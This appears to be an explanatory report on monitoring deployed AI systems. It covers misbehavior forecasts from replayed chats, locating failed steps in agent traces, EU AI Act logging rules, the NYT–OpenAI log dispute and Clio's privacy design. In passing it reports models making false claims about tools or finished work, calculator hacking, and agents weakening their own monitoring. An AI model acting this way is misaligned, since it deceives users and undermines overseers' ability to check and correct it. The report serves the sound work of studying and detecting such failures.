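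Estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would be right half the time. They are useful for a rough idea of which problems are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is an improvement.

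Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, added two older models and looked at where the method fails. They found that 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. The errors were far larger for the six behaviors most closely tied to agents, such as false claims about tools or finished work. This is understandable, since about two-thirds of the conversations sampled from WildChat have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. The replays still produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at roughly its real rate, although the old conversations couldn't have contained it.

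Outsiders also usually can't see a model's full reasoning, which some graders need in order to tell a lie from a mistake. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning from the grader, the average error for misaligned behavior rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. But the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, because the grader could no longer see whether the reasoning included doubts that the answer left out.

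They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. For the 11 models also tested with Petri, Anthropic's tool for putting models in invented high-stakes situations, the two rankings were almost identical. Sheahan and Carroll warn that the agreement may mean only that both methods largely measure ordinary faults, such as poor handling of uncertainty. An OpenAI judge may also favor OpenAI's models.

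### What a clean sample can't rule out

Finding no cases of a behavior in a sample doesn't mean that the behavior never occurs. If its true rate is p, the chance of seeing no cases in 100,000 independent conversations is (1 − p)^100,000. The highest rate that would still produce an empty sample one time in twenty is the solution to:

(1 − p)^100,000 = 0.05

This gives p ≈ 3 / 100,000. As a general rule, no cases in n conversations leaves room for a true rate of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence:

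| Conversations replayed, with no cases found | Rate still possible, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 300 |
| 40,000 | 7.5 |
| 100,000 | 3 |
| 700,000 | 0.4 |

If the shop replays all 40,000 conversations from a month and finds no cases of a particular serious failure, it should still allow for about three a month. The rule also holds only if the grader catches every case. If it catches only half, the possible rate doubles.

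OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviors that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a million replays, and a team would need about 30 million replays for a 95% chance of seeing it. OpenAI therefore continues to use deliberate attacks and specially written tests to look for rare but severe harms.

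The search for new kinds of misbehavior has a similar limit. It found none in the 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations, which Williams and colleagues calculate rules out any new kind with a rate above about 2.9 per 100,000. That figure is higher than the 0.4 in the table because they assume the search reliably detects a behavior only if it appears at least ten times. The evidence for that assumption is thin. The search found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1, but the researchers already knew about it by then, and it was fairly common.

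### Smaller teams and other kinds of traffic

The main study excluded traffic from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex and OpenAI's own employees, as well as Temporary Chats and conversations with attached files. It included only users who allow OpenAI to use their conversations to improve its models. The forecasts therefore don't apply directly to the shop's assistant, which reaches the model through the API and has its own instructions, documents and tools. A model that rarely invents tool results in ChatGPT may do so more often when the shop's order system returns an unfamiliar error.

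The shop has to replay its own conversations, but a modest number is enough to detect large changes in common failures. Suppose the current model answers wrongly in 2% of conversations. If the old and new models each replay the same 2,000, and wrong answers rise from 40 to 80, the z-score is at least 40/√120, or about 3.7. If the failure rate is only 0.05% and the new model doubles it, the same 2,000 conversations would produce about one wrong answer from the old model and two from the new one, which is too small a difference to show that the rate has changed.

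Replaying more of the conversations in which a particular failure could occur is often better than enlarging the sample by pooling several months, because older conversations may no longer resemble what customers ask. Suppose the shop is worried about refunds after the deadline, and 1,000 of its 40,000 monthly conversations involve one. If it replays those 1,000 and finds no improper approval, there could still be up to about three a month. Replaying all 40,000 and finding none would give the same limit but take 40 times as many replays. The shop should also replay a random sample of the rest, because its search for refund conversations will miss some and other kinds of failure may occur elsewhere.

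The shop needs invented cases to find failures too rare to appear in its logs. It can write 200 conversations in which customers use different excuses to get a late refund, and run every new version on them. If 10 of the 200 end in a refund, the shop can't conclude that 5% of real attempts would, because it chose the excuses. But each of those refunds gives the team a specific fault to fix before release, even if no customer has tried that excuse yet.

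## Finding the failed step in an agent's trace

A replay can show that a new model fails more often, but the team still has to find out what went wrong in each run. A run may contain dozens or hundreds of steps, and *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) points out that a single early decision may have caused the failure. An ordinary program usually stops with an error message where it fails, but an agent can carry on without one, as *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes, and the consequences may appear only many steps later.

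### A misread date

Suppose that on April 20 a customer asks the web shop's assistant for a refund on a keyboard. The shop has just added a European warehouse, whose system writes dates with the day first.

| Step | What happens | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. `get_order` | Returns "delivered 02/04/2026", meaning April 2 | Yes |
| 2. Model call | Notes that the keyboard arrived on February 4 | No |
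| 3. Policy search | Finds the 30-day limit | Yes |
| 4. `days_between` | Counts 75 days from February 4 to April 20 | Yes, for the dates it received |
| 5. Policy search | Looks for exceptions for late returns and finds an offer of store credit | Yes |
| 6. Model call | Tells the customer that the return is 45 days late and offers store credit | No, because of step 2 |

The customer actually had 12 days left. The complaint will be about step 6, but a reviewer who checks that step will see the right policy, correct arithmetic and an answer that follows from both. No tool failed, so the default trace records no error.

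In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 agent runs on benchmark tasks. In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own. In software runs, 40.4% of the steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3.0% of those that followed a correct one. Many visible errors, such as rejected commands, are therefore consequences of an earlier mistake.

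*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls an error decisive if correcting it, with all earlier steps unchanged, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the decisive one. The assistant could still have saved the run at step 6 by rereading the order, so steps 2 and 6 both qualify, and step 2 is the decisive error. The best fix may still be at step 1, which contains no mistake, because the model would be unlikely to misread the date if the order tool returned "April 2, 2026".

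### How often models find the right step

Zhang and colleagues built the Who&When dataset from 184 failures in 127 systems of cooperating agents that were answering questions that require research. People designed one of the systems, Magentic-One, and its logs have up to 130 steps. An algorithm assembled the others, and their logs have at most ten steps.

Three experts read the logs and labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure. This took 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per failure, and they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before discussing them. Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o try to identify the same agent and step in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake.

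| Method | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| Whole log | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

These averages give equal weight to Magentic-One and the other systems, and to tests with and without the correct answer to the original question. Reading the whole log helps a model judge how the agents' work fits together, but this method did worse than guessing at finding the exact step. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

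*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) sets a broader task, in which a model has to find every error in a trace and name its type. It doesn't score models on picking the responsible agent. The dataset has 148 traces in OpenTelemetry's format, with 1,987 spans in which annotators marked 841 errors. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% for getting both the location and the type right. On web-research traces, it scored 55% for location alone and 18% for both. On software traces, it scored 24% and 5%. The software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens, and three of the eight models couldn't process that set.

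Accuracy has improved considerably since then. *FALAT* (2026) describes a method that follows the dependencies between steps to separate original errors from inherited ones. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a filter that removes unlikely suspects before a model judges the rest. Rahman and colleagues tested six general-purpose models without such help on TRAVERSE, a dataset of naturally occurring failures in which annotators marked the first mistake. The best results are:

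| Test | Responsible agent found | Exact step found |
|---|---|---|
| *FALAT*, systems assembled by an algorithm | 68.0% | 46.0% |
| *FALAT*, systems designed by people | 73.0% | 29.1% |
| *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems*, overall | 72.3% | 50.0% |
| TRAVERSE, science runs (10 steps on average) | Not tested | 63.2% |
| TRAVERSE, computer use (33 steps) | Not tested | 32.3% |
| TRAVERSE, software (28 steps) | Not tested | 26.8% |

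General-purpose models therefore still miss the first mistake in more than two-thirds of the long runs. They often come close, though. GPT-5.5 got within three steps of it in 49% of the software runs, about twice the rate expected from random guessing in a run of average length. The test didn't include newer models such as Fable 5 or GPT-6 Astra, which may do better.

Specialized training also helps. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, that located mistakes more accurately than the much larger general-purpose models. In October, *ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a method that scores each step using a language model's internal values. On Who&When, it beat the best competing method tested by 5.65 points on the algorithm-generated systems and 9.19 points on Magentic-One.

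Detecting that a run contains a mistake is easier than finding the step where it happened, but false alarms are a serious problem in both tasks. GPT-5.5 flagged 82% of the failed software runs in TRAVERSE, and its precision of 61% implies that it also flagged about 55% of the correct ones.

### Tests that give away the answer

Labeling natural failures is slow, so some newer datasets plant errors instead. Who&When Pro does this by adding an instruction to an agent's prompt at one step and letting the run continue. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) found that planting errors this way can leave clues unrelated to the mistake. In 310 of 311 runs by an agent that plays text games, the recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted error, so choosing the last step with any reasoning identified the failed step 99.7% of the time.

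Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, compared with 58.8% for GPT-4.1. When the researchers filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, because the models had learned to find where the text stopped. GPT-4.1's score fell by only about 4 points.

On another dataset, a classifier that read each step in isolation found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones. GPT-4.1 found 48% of the planted errors and 55% of the natural ones. Such a classifier couldn't reliably find the shop's error, because "arrived on February 4" looks wrong only when compared with the order record. The shop should test any such tool on natural failures from its own traces before relying on it. Labeling 50 of these failures would take about 23 hours at the pace of the Who&When experts.

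### From a suspect to a cause

Narrowing the candidates first usually makes a judge more accurate. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read the whole log to pick an agent, then check that agent's steps one at a time. On Magentic-One's logs, this raised exact-step accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3%, but used about 149,000 tokens, compared with 17,000 for reading the log once. The filter in *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* raised GPT-5's step accuracy by 13.6 points.

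Wang and colleagues warn in their survey of agent logs that shortening a trace too early may discard the decisive evidence, which later analysis can't recover. Suppose a summarizer reduces the shop's first two steps to "order delivered in February". The summary no longer contains the original date, so even a perfect judge couldn't find the misreading. The shop should keep the full trace and let the judge go back to it.

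Another approach is to compare repeated runs of the same task. FAMAS, one of the methods in the survey, gives each agent and action a suspicion score based on its appearances in failed and successful runs. Suppose the shop runs the keyboard request 20 times and 8 runs fail:

| Event | Failed runs (8) | Successful runs (12) |
|---|---|---|
| Model reads the date as February 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Agent searches for late-return exceptions | 8 | 0 |
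| Agent searches for the refund limit | 8 | 12 |

The comparison rules out the search for the refund limit, but the other two events still seem equally likely to be the cause. The agent looks for exceptions only because it treats the return as late, and we can't tell from the counts which event is the cause and which is the consequence.

To tell the two possible causes apart, the shop has to change one event at a time and rerun the steps after it. It could replace "February 4" with "April 2" after step 2 and let the agent continue 20 times, then restore the original note, remove the search for exceptions, and run another 20 continuations. If the first change produces 19 refunds and the second produces none, the misreading was the cause. The shop also needs 20 continuations with nothing changed, because an agent sometimes recovers by chance.

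DoVer, another method in the survey, tests suspected steps by editing a message or plan and rerunning what follows. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that reading a finished trace isn't enough to distinguish a cause from something that merely occurs alongside it. This applies whether the reader is a person or a model. The definition behind Who&When depends on what would have happened after a correction, but the experts estimated this from the logs.

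A rerun is informative only if it starts from the same situation as the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment whose tools failed at random, restored each one several times, and continued each run with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed every difference.

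None of these differences changed the final result, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. A team should rerun some traces unedited and compare the reruns with the originals step by step. None of the change-and-rerun methods that Pakhomov and Nijkamp reviewed comes with a figure for how often its restored runs match the originals.

The agent may also have changed something outside the trace. If the assistant had marked the keyboard as ineligible in the order system, correcting its note about the date wouldn't undo that change. The shop would have to restore the order record too, or start the rerun from before the mistake.

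### Failures that belong to no single step

In about 43% of the failed runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

Other failures arise from interactions between agents, such as handoffs, and Wang and colleagues conclude that labels for single agents or steps are inadequate for these. Suppose an agent at the warehouse sends the delivery date with the day first, and the shop's assistant reads it with the month first. Both agents are following their instructions, and the failure comes from the lack of an agreed format. In *Agent System Operations*, Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) describe similar faults in planning, such as a missing subtask or circular dependencies between tasks, often with no single agent to blame.

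The shop's order system could keep a separate log of each request and reply, which the shop could use to investigate such handoffs and check the assistant's own trace. A trace is stronger evidence when the agent cannot alter it, because agents can weaken their own monitoring. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed cases of its agents doing this.

### Patterns across many traces

A judge that is often wrong about single runs can still be useful across many runs. All three of Zhang and colleagues' methods identified the agent that caused the most failures in Magentic-One. Such a pattern may be all a team needs to decide what to fix. The Claude Code audit similarly relied on counts from thousands of sessions.

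Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues (2026), in *Insights Generator*, describe a system that searches for such patterns. A user asks a question about a collection of traces, and a coordinating agent divides up the work:

1. Agents called Scouts read a sample of the traces and propose explanations.
2. The coordinator chooses which explanations to test.
3. An agent called an Investigator takes one explanation, checks it against every trace, and marks it confirmed, refuted or inconclusive.
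4. The coordinator orders more rounds if it needs them, then writes the report.

Only confirmed findings go into the report. Each must include the pattern's frequency in a named group of traces, specific traces as evidence, and a suggested fix.

At the shop, a Scout might notice a few wrong refusals on European orders. An Investigator could then find that 54 of 60 wrong refusals concerned items that arrived in the first 12 days of a month, although only about 39% of all deliveries arrive then. This pattern, which nobody could see in a single trace, suggests that the model is reading the day as the month, a mistake it can't make with a date like "25/04".

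Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a collection of attacks on agents. Responses from online services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks, but they also accounted for 84.6% of the test cases, so the first figure does not show that such responses are especially dangerous.

Manglik and colleagues tested whether their reports help people improve an agent. They gave 12 software engineers 90 minutes each to work on an agent that edits spreadsheets. Half received a report from Insights Generator, and half received one from Claude Code working with subagents. The original agent solved 27.0% of the test tasks. The engineers' versions solved 57.4% with the first report and 43.2% with the second (p = 0.016).

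No group worked without a report, so it is unclear how much of the 30.4 points came from the engineers' own skill. The 14-point gap between the groups is better evidence for Insights Generator. But everyone in a group read the same report, so the gap might have been different with another pair of reports.

In a second experiment, a coding agent made the changes, and this time one version of it had no traces or report. That version raised the spreadsheet agent's pass rate from 41–44% to 78%, and the version with Insights Generator's reports raised it to 84%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on the analysis. In one of the two trials, the versions tied.

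The results were weaker on APEX-Agents, a set of long professional tasks with about 13 times as many tool calls per trace. Engineers with Insights Generator's report raised the success rate from 19.4% to 20.5%, a gain of about 1.5 tasks out of 144. The other group's changes lowered it to 18.4%, and the difference between the groups was just short of statistically significant.

When the coding agent worked on APEX-Agents, its best version solved 42 tasks with Insights Generator's reports and 35 without them. The analysis for those reports cost about $174 per round. When spending was capped at $50 or less, the best versions solved 33 or 34 tasks, no better than without reports. Using the cheaper open-weight model GLM-5.3 Flash for the analysis cut the cost to about $19 per report, and the best version again solved 34 tasks. A team considering such a tool should first see how far a coding agent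 gets without it.

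## Who may keep and read the logs: EU law, a court order and privacy tools

To find the misread delivery date in the keyboard case, a reviewer has to read the order record and what the model wrote about it. The same trace may contain the customer's name and address, and perhaps a remark that they are returning the keyboard because an illness keeps them from typing. Such personal information is why OpenTelemetry leaves text out by default, and why Anthropic's engineers often couldn't read the conversations they needed in 2025.

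*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists the risk to privacy among the main barriers to monitoring. The report comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which held three workshops in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. One participant asked how to review system logs "in a privacy preserving manner". Removing names may not be enough, because timestamps and details of an agent's activities can help an outsider work out who was using it. Participants also wanted standards for what to monitor and how, but the report sets none and mainly documents open problems.

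### What the EU AI Act requires

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first, in Annex III, covers stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The second, under Annex I, covers AI built into products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The web shop's refund assistant is probably in neither group, but the rules would very likely apply if the shop used a similar agent to rank job applicants.

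The Act gives providers and deployers separate duties. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts its own name on it. A deployer uses the system in its work. A shop that builds and uses its own ranking tool would be both.

| Article | Who | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs for at least six months |
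| 26 | Deployer | Monitor the system, report risks and serious incidents, and keep the logs for at least six months |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyze data on the system's performance after sale, following a written plan |

The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires the logs to help identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in use. A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. Replacing the model behind the ranking tool might be one.

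Both Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, which reproduces the provider's duty, and the European Commission's text of *Article 26* make an exception to the six months where other laws, especially on data protection, provide otherwise. The period must also suit the system's purpose, so it may need to be longer. Each company has to keep only the logs under its control. The shop would have to keep its own traces, but it couldn't keep a record of which of Anthropic's servers had answered, because it never receives one.

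A deployer that has reason to think a system presents a risk must stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. The deployer can do this only if someone looks at the logs, so storing them for six months isn't enough to comply with Article 26.

None of these logging duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an EU regulation that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2, 2028 for Annex I systems. In the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers blamed delays in technical standards and setting up national oversight, which had made compliance harder than expected.

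Article 72 is in a different chapter from the postponed rules, but it will probably have little effect before the new dates, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules that define those systems are among the ones postponed. The European Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance and a template for the monitoring plan, according to its text of *Article 72*. That would leave providers of Annex III systems only three months to use them.

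### Must the logs contain prompts and answers?

Article 12 requires a record of "events" but doesn't specify whether that includes the text that people and models write. appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the Act gives no specific guidance on what data to record. The paper suggests detecting drift as one way to monitor a system after sale, and experiment tracking as a way to trace a system back to its training data.

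The purposes of the logs are a reason to keep the text. If the ranking tool invents a gap in an applicant's work history, a default OpenTelemetry trace would show only a successful request. It would be hard to argue that such a log helps identify a risk to applicants.

The argument for keeping less starts with the one kind of system for which Article 12 does list minimum contents, remote biometric identification. For these systems, which might compare faces in a crowd with a database, the log must include:

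- when each use started and ended;
- the database that the system searched;
- the input data for searches that led to a match;
- the people who verified the results.

Lawmakers therefore required logs to include input data where they wanted it, and even then only for matches. EU data protection law also bars companies from collecting more personal data than they need. Both readings seem reasonable, and the Commission's guidance or the delayed standards may settle the question.

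Until then, the shop could follow the biometric example and keep the text for every applicant the tool ranks too low for an interview. It should also keep a random sample of the others, or it couldn't check whether the tool reports gaps that don't exist more often for the people it rejects.

NIST's workshops revealed similar uncertainty. Rao and colleagues observe that the difficulties with monitoring for legal compliance are mostly about what to monitor, and less about how. One paper in their review found that international standards and the AI Act define "AI system" differently.

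### The New York Times and ChatGPT's logs

A court can also override a company's own rules for deleting data. The New York Times sued OpenAI for copyright infringement in December 2023. In May 2025, the court ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had chosen to delete. Deletion might have destroyed evidence of copying, but OpenAI objected in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the users had nothing to do with the case. The duty to keep new conversations ended in September 2025.

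The next dispute was about who could read the logs. According to OpenAI, the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The two sides eventually disputed a sample of 20 million, which OpenAI had picked at random from conversations between December 2022 and November 2024. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reported that the sample excluded business and API customers, so a company like the web shop wouldn't have been affected.

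On November 7, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over all 20 million ChatGPT logs after removing identifying details. The newspapers wanted to see how people used ChatGPT to produce text that they say infringes their copyrights, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT repeat its articles. The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats* reported that Wang considered the logs relevant to that accusation too. Ordinary users' conversations can show whether ChatGPT repeats articles when prompts aren't written for a lawsuit.

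OpenAI offered to search the sample and hand over only the conversations that involved the newspapers, which would have exposed far fewer people. But a search for a newspaper's name would miss answers that copy an article without naming its source, and the newspapers couldn't have checked what it missed. Similarly, reviewers who read only the answers a hallucination grader flags can't find the hallucinations it missed.

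Wang found that OpenAI hadn't shown how the disclosure put users' privacy at risk, given the removal of identifying details and a court order restricting the use of the data. She repeated this in December when she refused to reconsider, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025). OpenAI still calls the disclosure an invasion of privacy. It says the de-identification process was "intended to remove or mask" private information, but gives no error rate. If the process failed in only 1 conversation in 10,000, about 2,000 of the 20 million would still contain identifying details, although the restrictions on access would limit the harm.

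In January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld Wang's orders and rejected the offer of a search, as ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reported. OpenAI complied. In March, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles, so they are more likely to contain copied text. The court dismissed some of the Times' claims in August, but that autumn the two sides were still arguing over the main question of whether OpenAI's use of the articles was fair use.

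### Studying conversations without reading them

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn from conversations without having people read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and answers a question about it, such as what task the user wants done. Its instructions are to leave out private information.
2. The system turns the answers into embeddings and groups similar ones.
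3. It drops any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, again without private information.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group whose summary still contains private details.
6. Analysts see the titles, summaries and sizes of the groups, arranged from broad topics to narrow ones.

To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in several languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right categories, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real conversations that wander between topics may be harder to classify.

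In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, no private information reached the final summaries. This is encouraging, but if each group needed at least 50 conversations, the test covered at most 100 groups. Even with no leaks in 100 groups, the true leak rate could be up to 3%.

Analyzing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024, so the shop could have analyzed a month's 40,000 for about $20. It would learn, for instance, that customers had started asking about customs charges. It probably wouldn't learn about the 20 wrong answers among those conversations, because they would fall short of the 50 needed to form their own group and would hardly affect the summary of a group of several thousand questions about returns. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding rare events, such as a single case of extreme misuse, and can't prove that a behavior never occurs.

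Even when a fault is common enough to form a group, the summary isn't enough to reproduce it. Sixty wrong refusals might appear in the summary as "customers dispute the age of their order". An engineer would know where to look but still need a trace with "02/04/2026" in it to find the cause.

Anthropic applies Clio's strongest privacy protections when it studies how people use Claude, but not when it looks for misuse. In misuse runs, the company drops the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can link the results to accounts. Staff who investigate a suspicious group can also read flagged conversations. In one case, Clio grouped requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but Anthropic found that the accounts were working together and removed them.

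Clio can also help find errors in other detectors. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the average rating of each group of conversations with how often its safety classifiers had flagged that group. The two mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements showed that the classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text and wrongly flagged résumés and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters. This is a low-effort way to look for whole categories of missed cases, though the rating model may miss some of the same cases as the classifiers.

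### Outside researchers and an outside attack

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, the company let groups from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR design their own studies, each covering about 250,000 conversations. The researchers saw only categories and percentages. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations.

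To reduce this risk, the groups first tried their questions on WildChat, the public collection that OpenAI also used for replays. Some questions worked there but gave misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected the wording was at fault.

Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns particularly about questions that force the model to find a problem. If the shop asked what the assistant had done wrong in each conversation, the model would name a fault, however small, in all 40,000. The question needs to allow "nothing" as a response, just as a grader needs to be able to pass an answer.

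Before the release, privacy specialists at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the published groups and failed, though they did link one group to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic planned to make the minimum group sizes much larger, which will protect users better but hide more of the uncommon faults.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, attacked a local copy of Clio and found that private facts from invented medical conversations could still leak despite its layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real traffic. Annamalai and colleagues disagree, and think that only formal privacy guarantees, such as Urania's, will be enough. Such a guarantee usually puts a mathematical limit on how much any one conversation can change the published results, so a system that has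 one can't also be used to find a single bad conversation.

### What remains after 15 days

For most teams, the default settings of a monitoring tool decide how far back they can investigate. The terms in Datadog's *LLM Observability* are a good example:

| Record | Standard period | Longest paid extension |
|---|---|---|
| Traces and spans | 15 days | 90 days |
| Experiment results | 15 days, or 90 with a monthly or annual contract | 12 months |
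| Evaluation datasets | 3 years | None listed |

The longest extension for traces is about half of the six months the AI Act requires, so a company with a high-risk system would have to store a copy elsewhere.

Suppose the shop's assistant ran on Claude in the summer of 2025, and the shop first looked for signs of the three serving faults on September 17, the day Anthropic published its account:

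| Traces kept for | Oldest trace | What the shop could still study |
|---|---|---|
| 15 days | September 2 | The last days of the faults, but not the worst hour, on August 31 |
| 30 days | August 18 | The worst hour and both token faults, but nothing from before the routing error |
| 60 days | July 19 | All three faults and 17 normal days before them |
| 90 days | June 19 | All three faults and 47 normal days before them |

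The shop needs the traces from the normal days to tell whether the bad answers were unusual. With only 15 or 30 days of traces, it would have no earlier period to compare with.

It is cheaper to copy selected traces into an evaluation dataset, which Datadog keeps for three years. The shop should copy every confirmed failure, with everything needed to replay it, and about 200 random traces a month as a baseline. A fault that affected 10% of answers would show up in about 20 of those 200, but the shop would have to catch rare faults through complaints and graders before the traces expire.

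Keeping customers' words for three years creates a privacy problem. Datadog includes a scanner that finds and removes sensitive information, but removing too much can destroy the evidence. The keyboard case makes sense without the customer's name and address, but not without the delivery date. Some organizations disguise dates by shifting them all by the same number of days. A shift of 23 days would preserve the shop's 30-day calculation, but it would turn "02/04/2026" into "25/04/2026", which can't be read as month first. A model that still confused days with months would therefore pass every test that used the saved case.

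Removing names doesn't necessarily make a saved trace anonymous. The EU's data protection authorities have drafted three criteria for anonymous data, which Anthropic uses to check its own releases. Under these criteria, nobody should be able to single out one person's record, link it to other information about that person, or infer something specific about them. A full conversation will often fail the first criterion because no other customer had the same one.

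The shop may therefore have to delete a saved case when a customer asks it to. It can do that only if each case has an identifier linking it to the original conversation. After deleting a case, the shop should leave it out of comparisons with earlier experiment runs.
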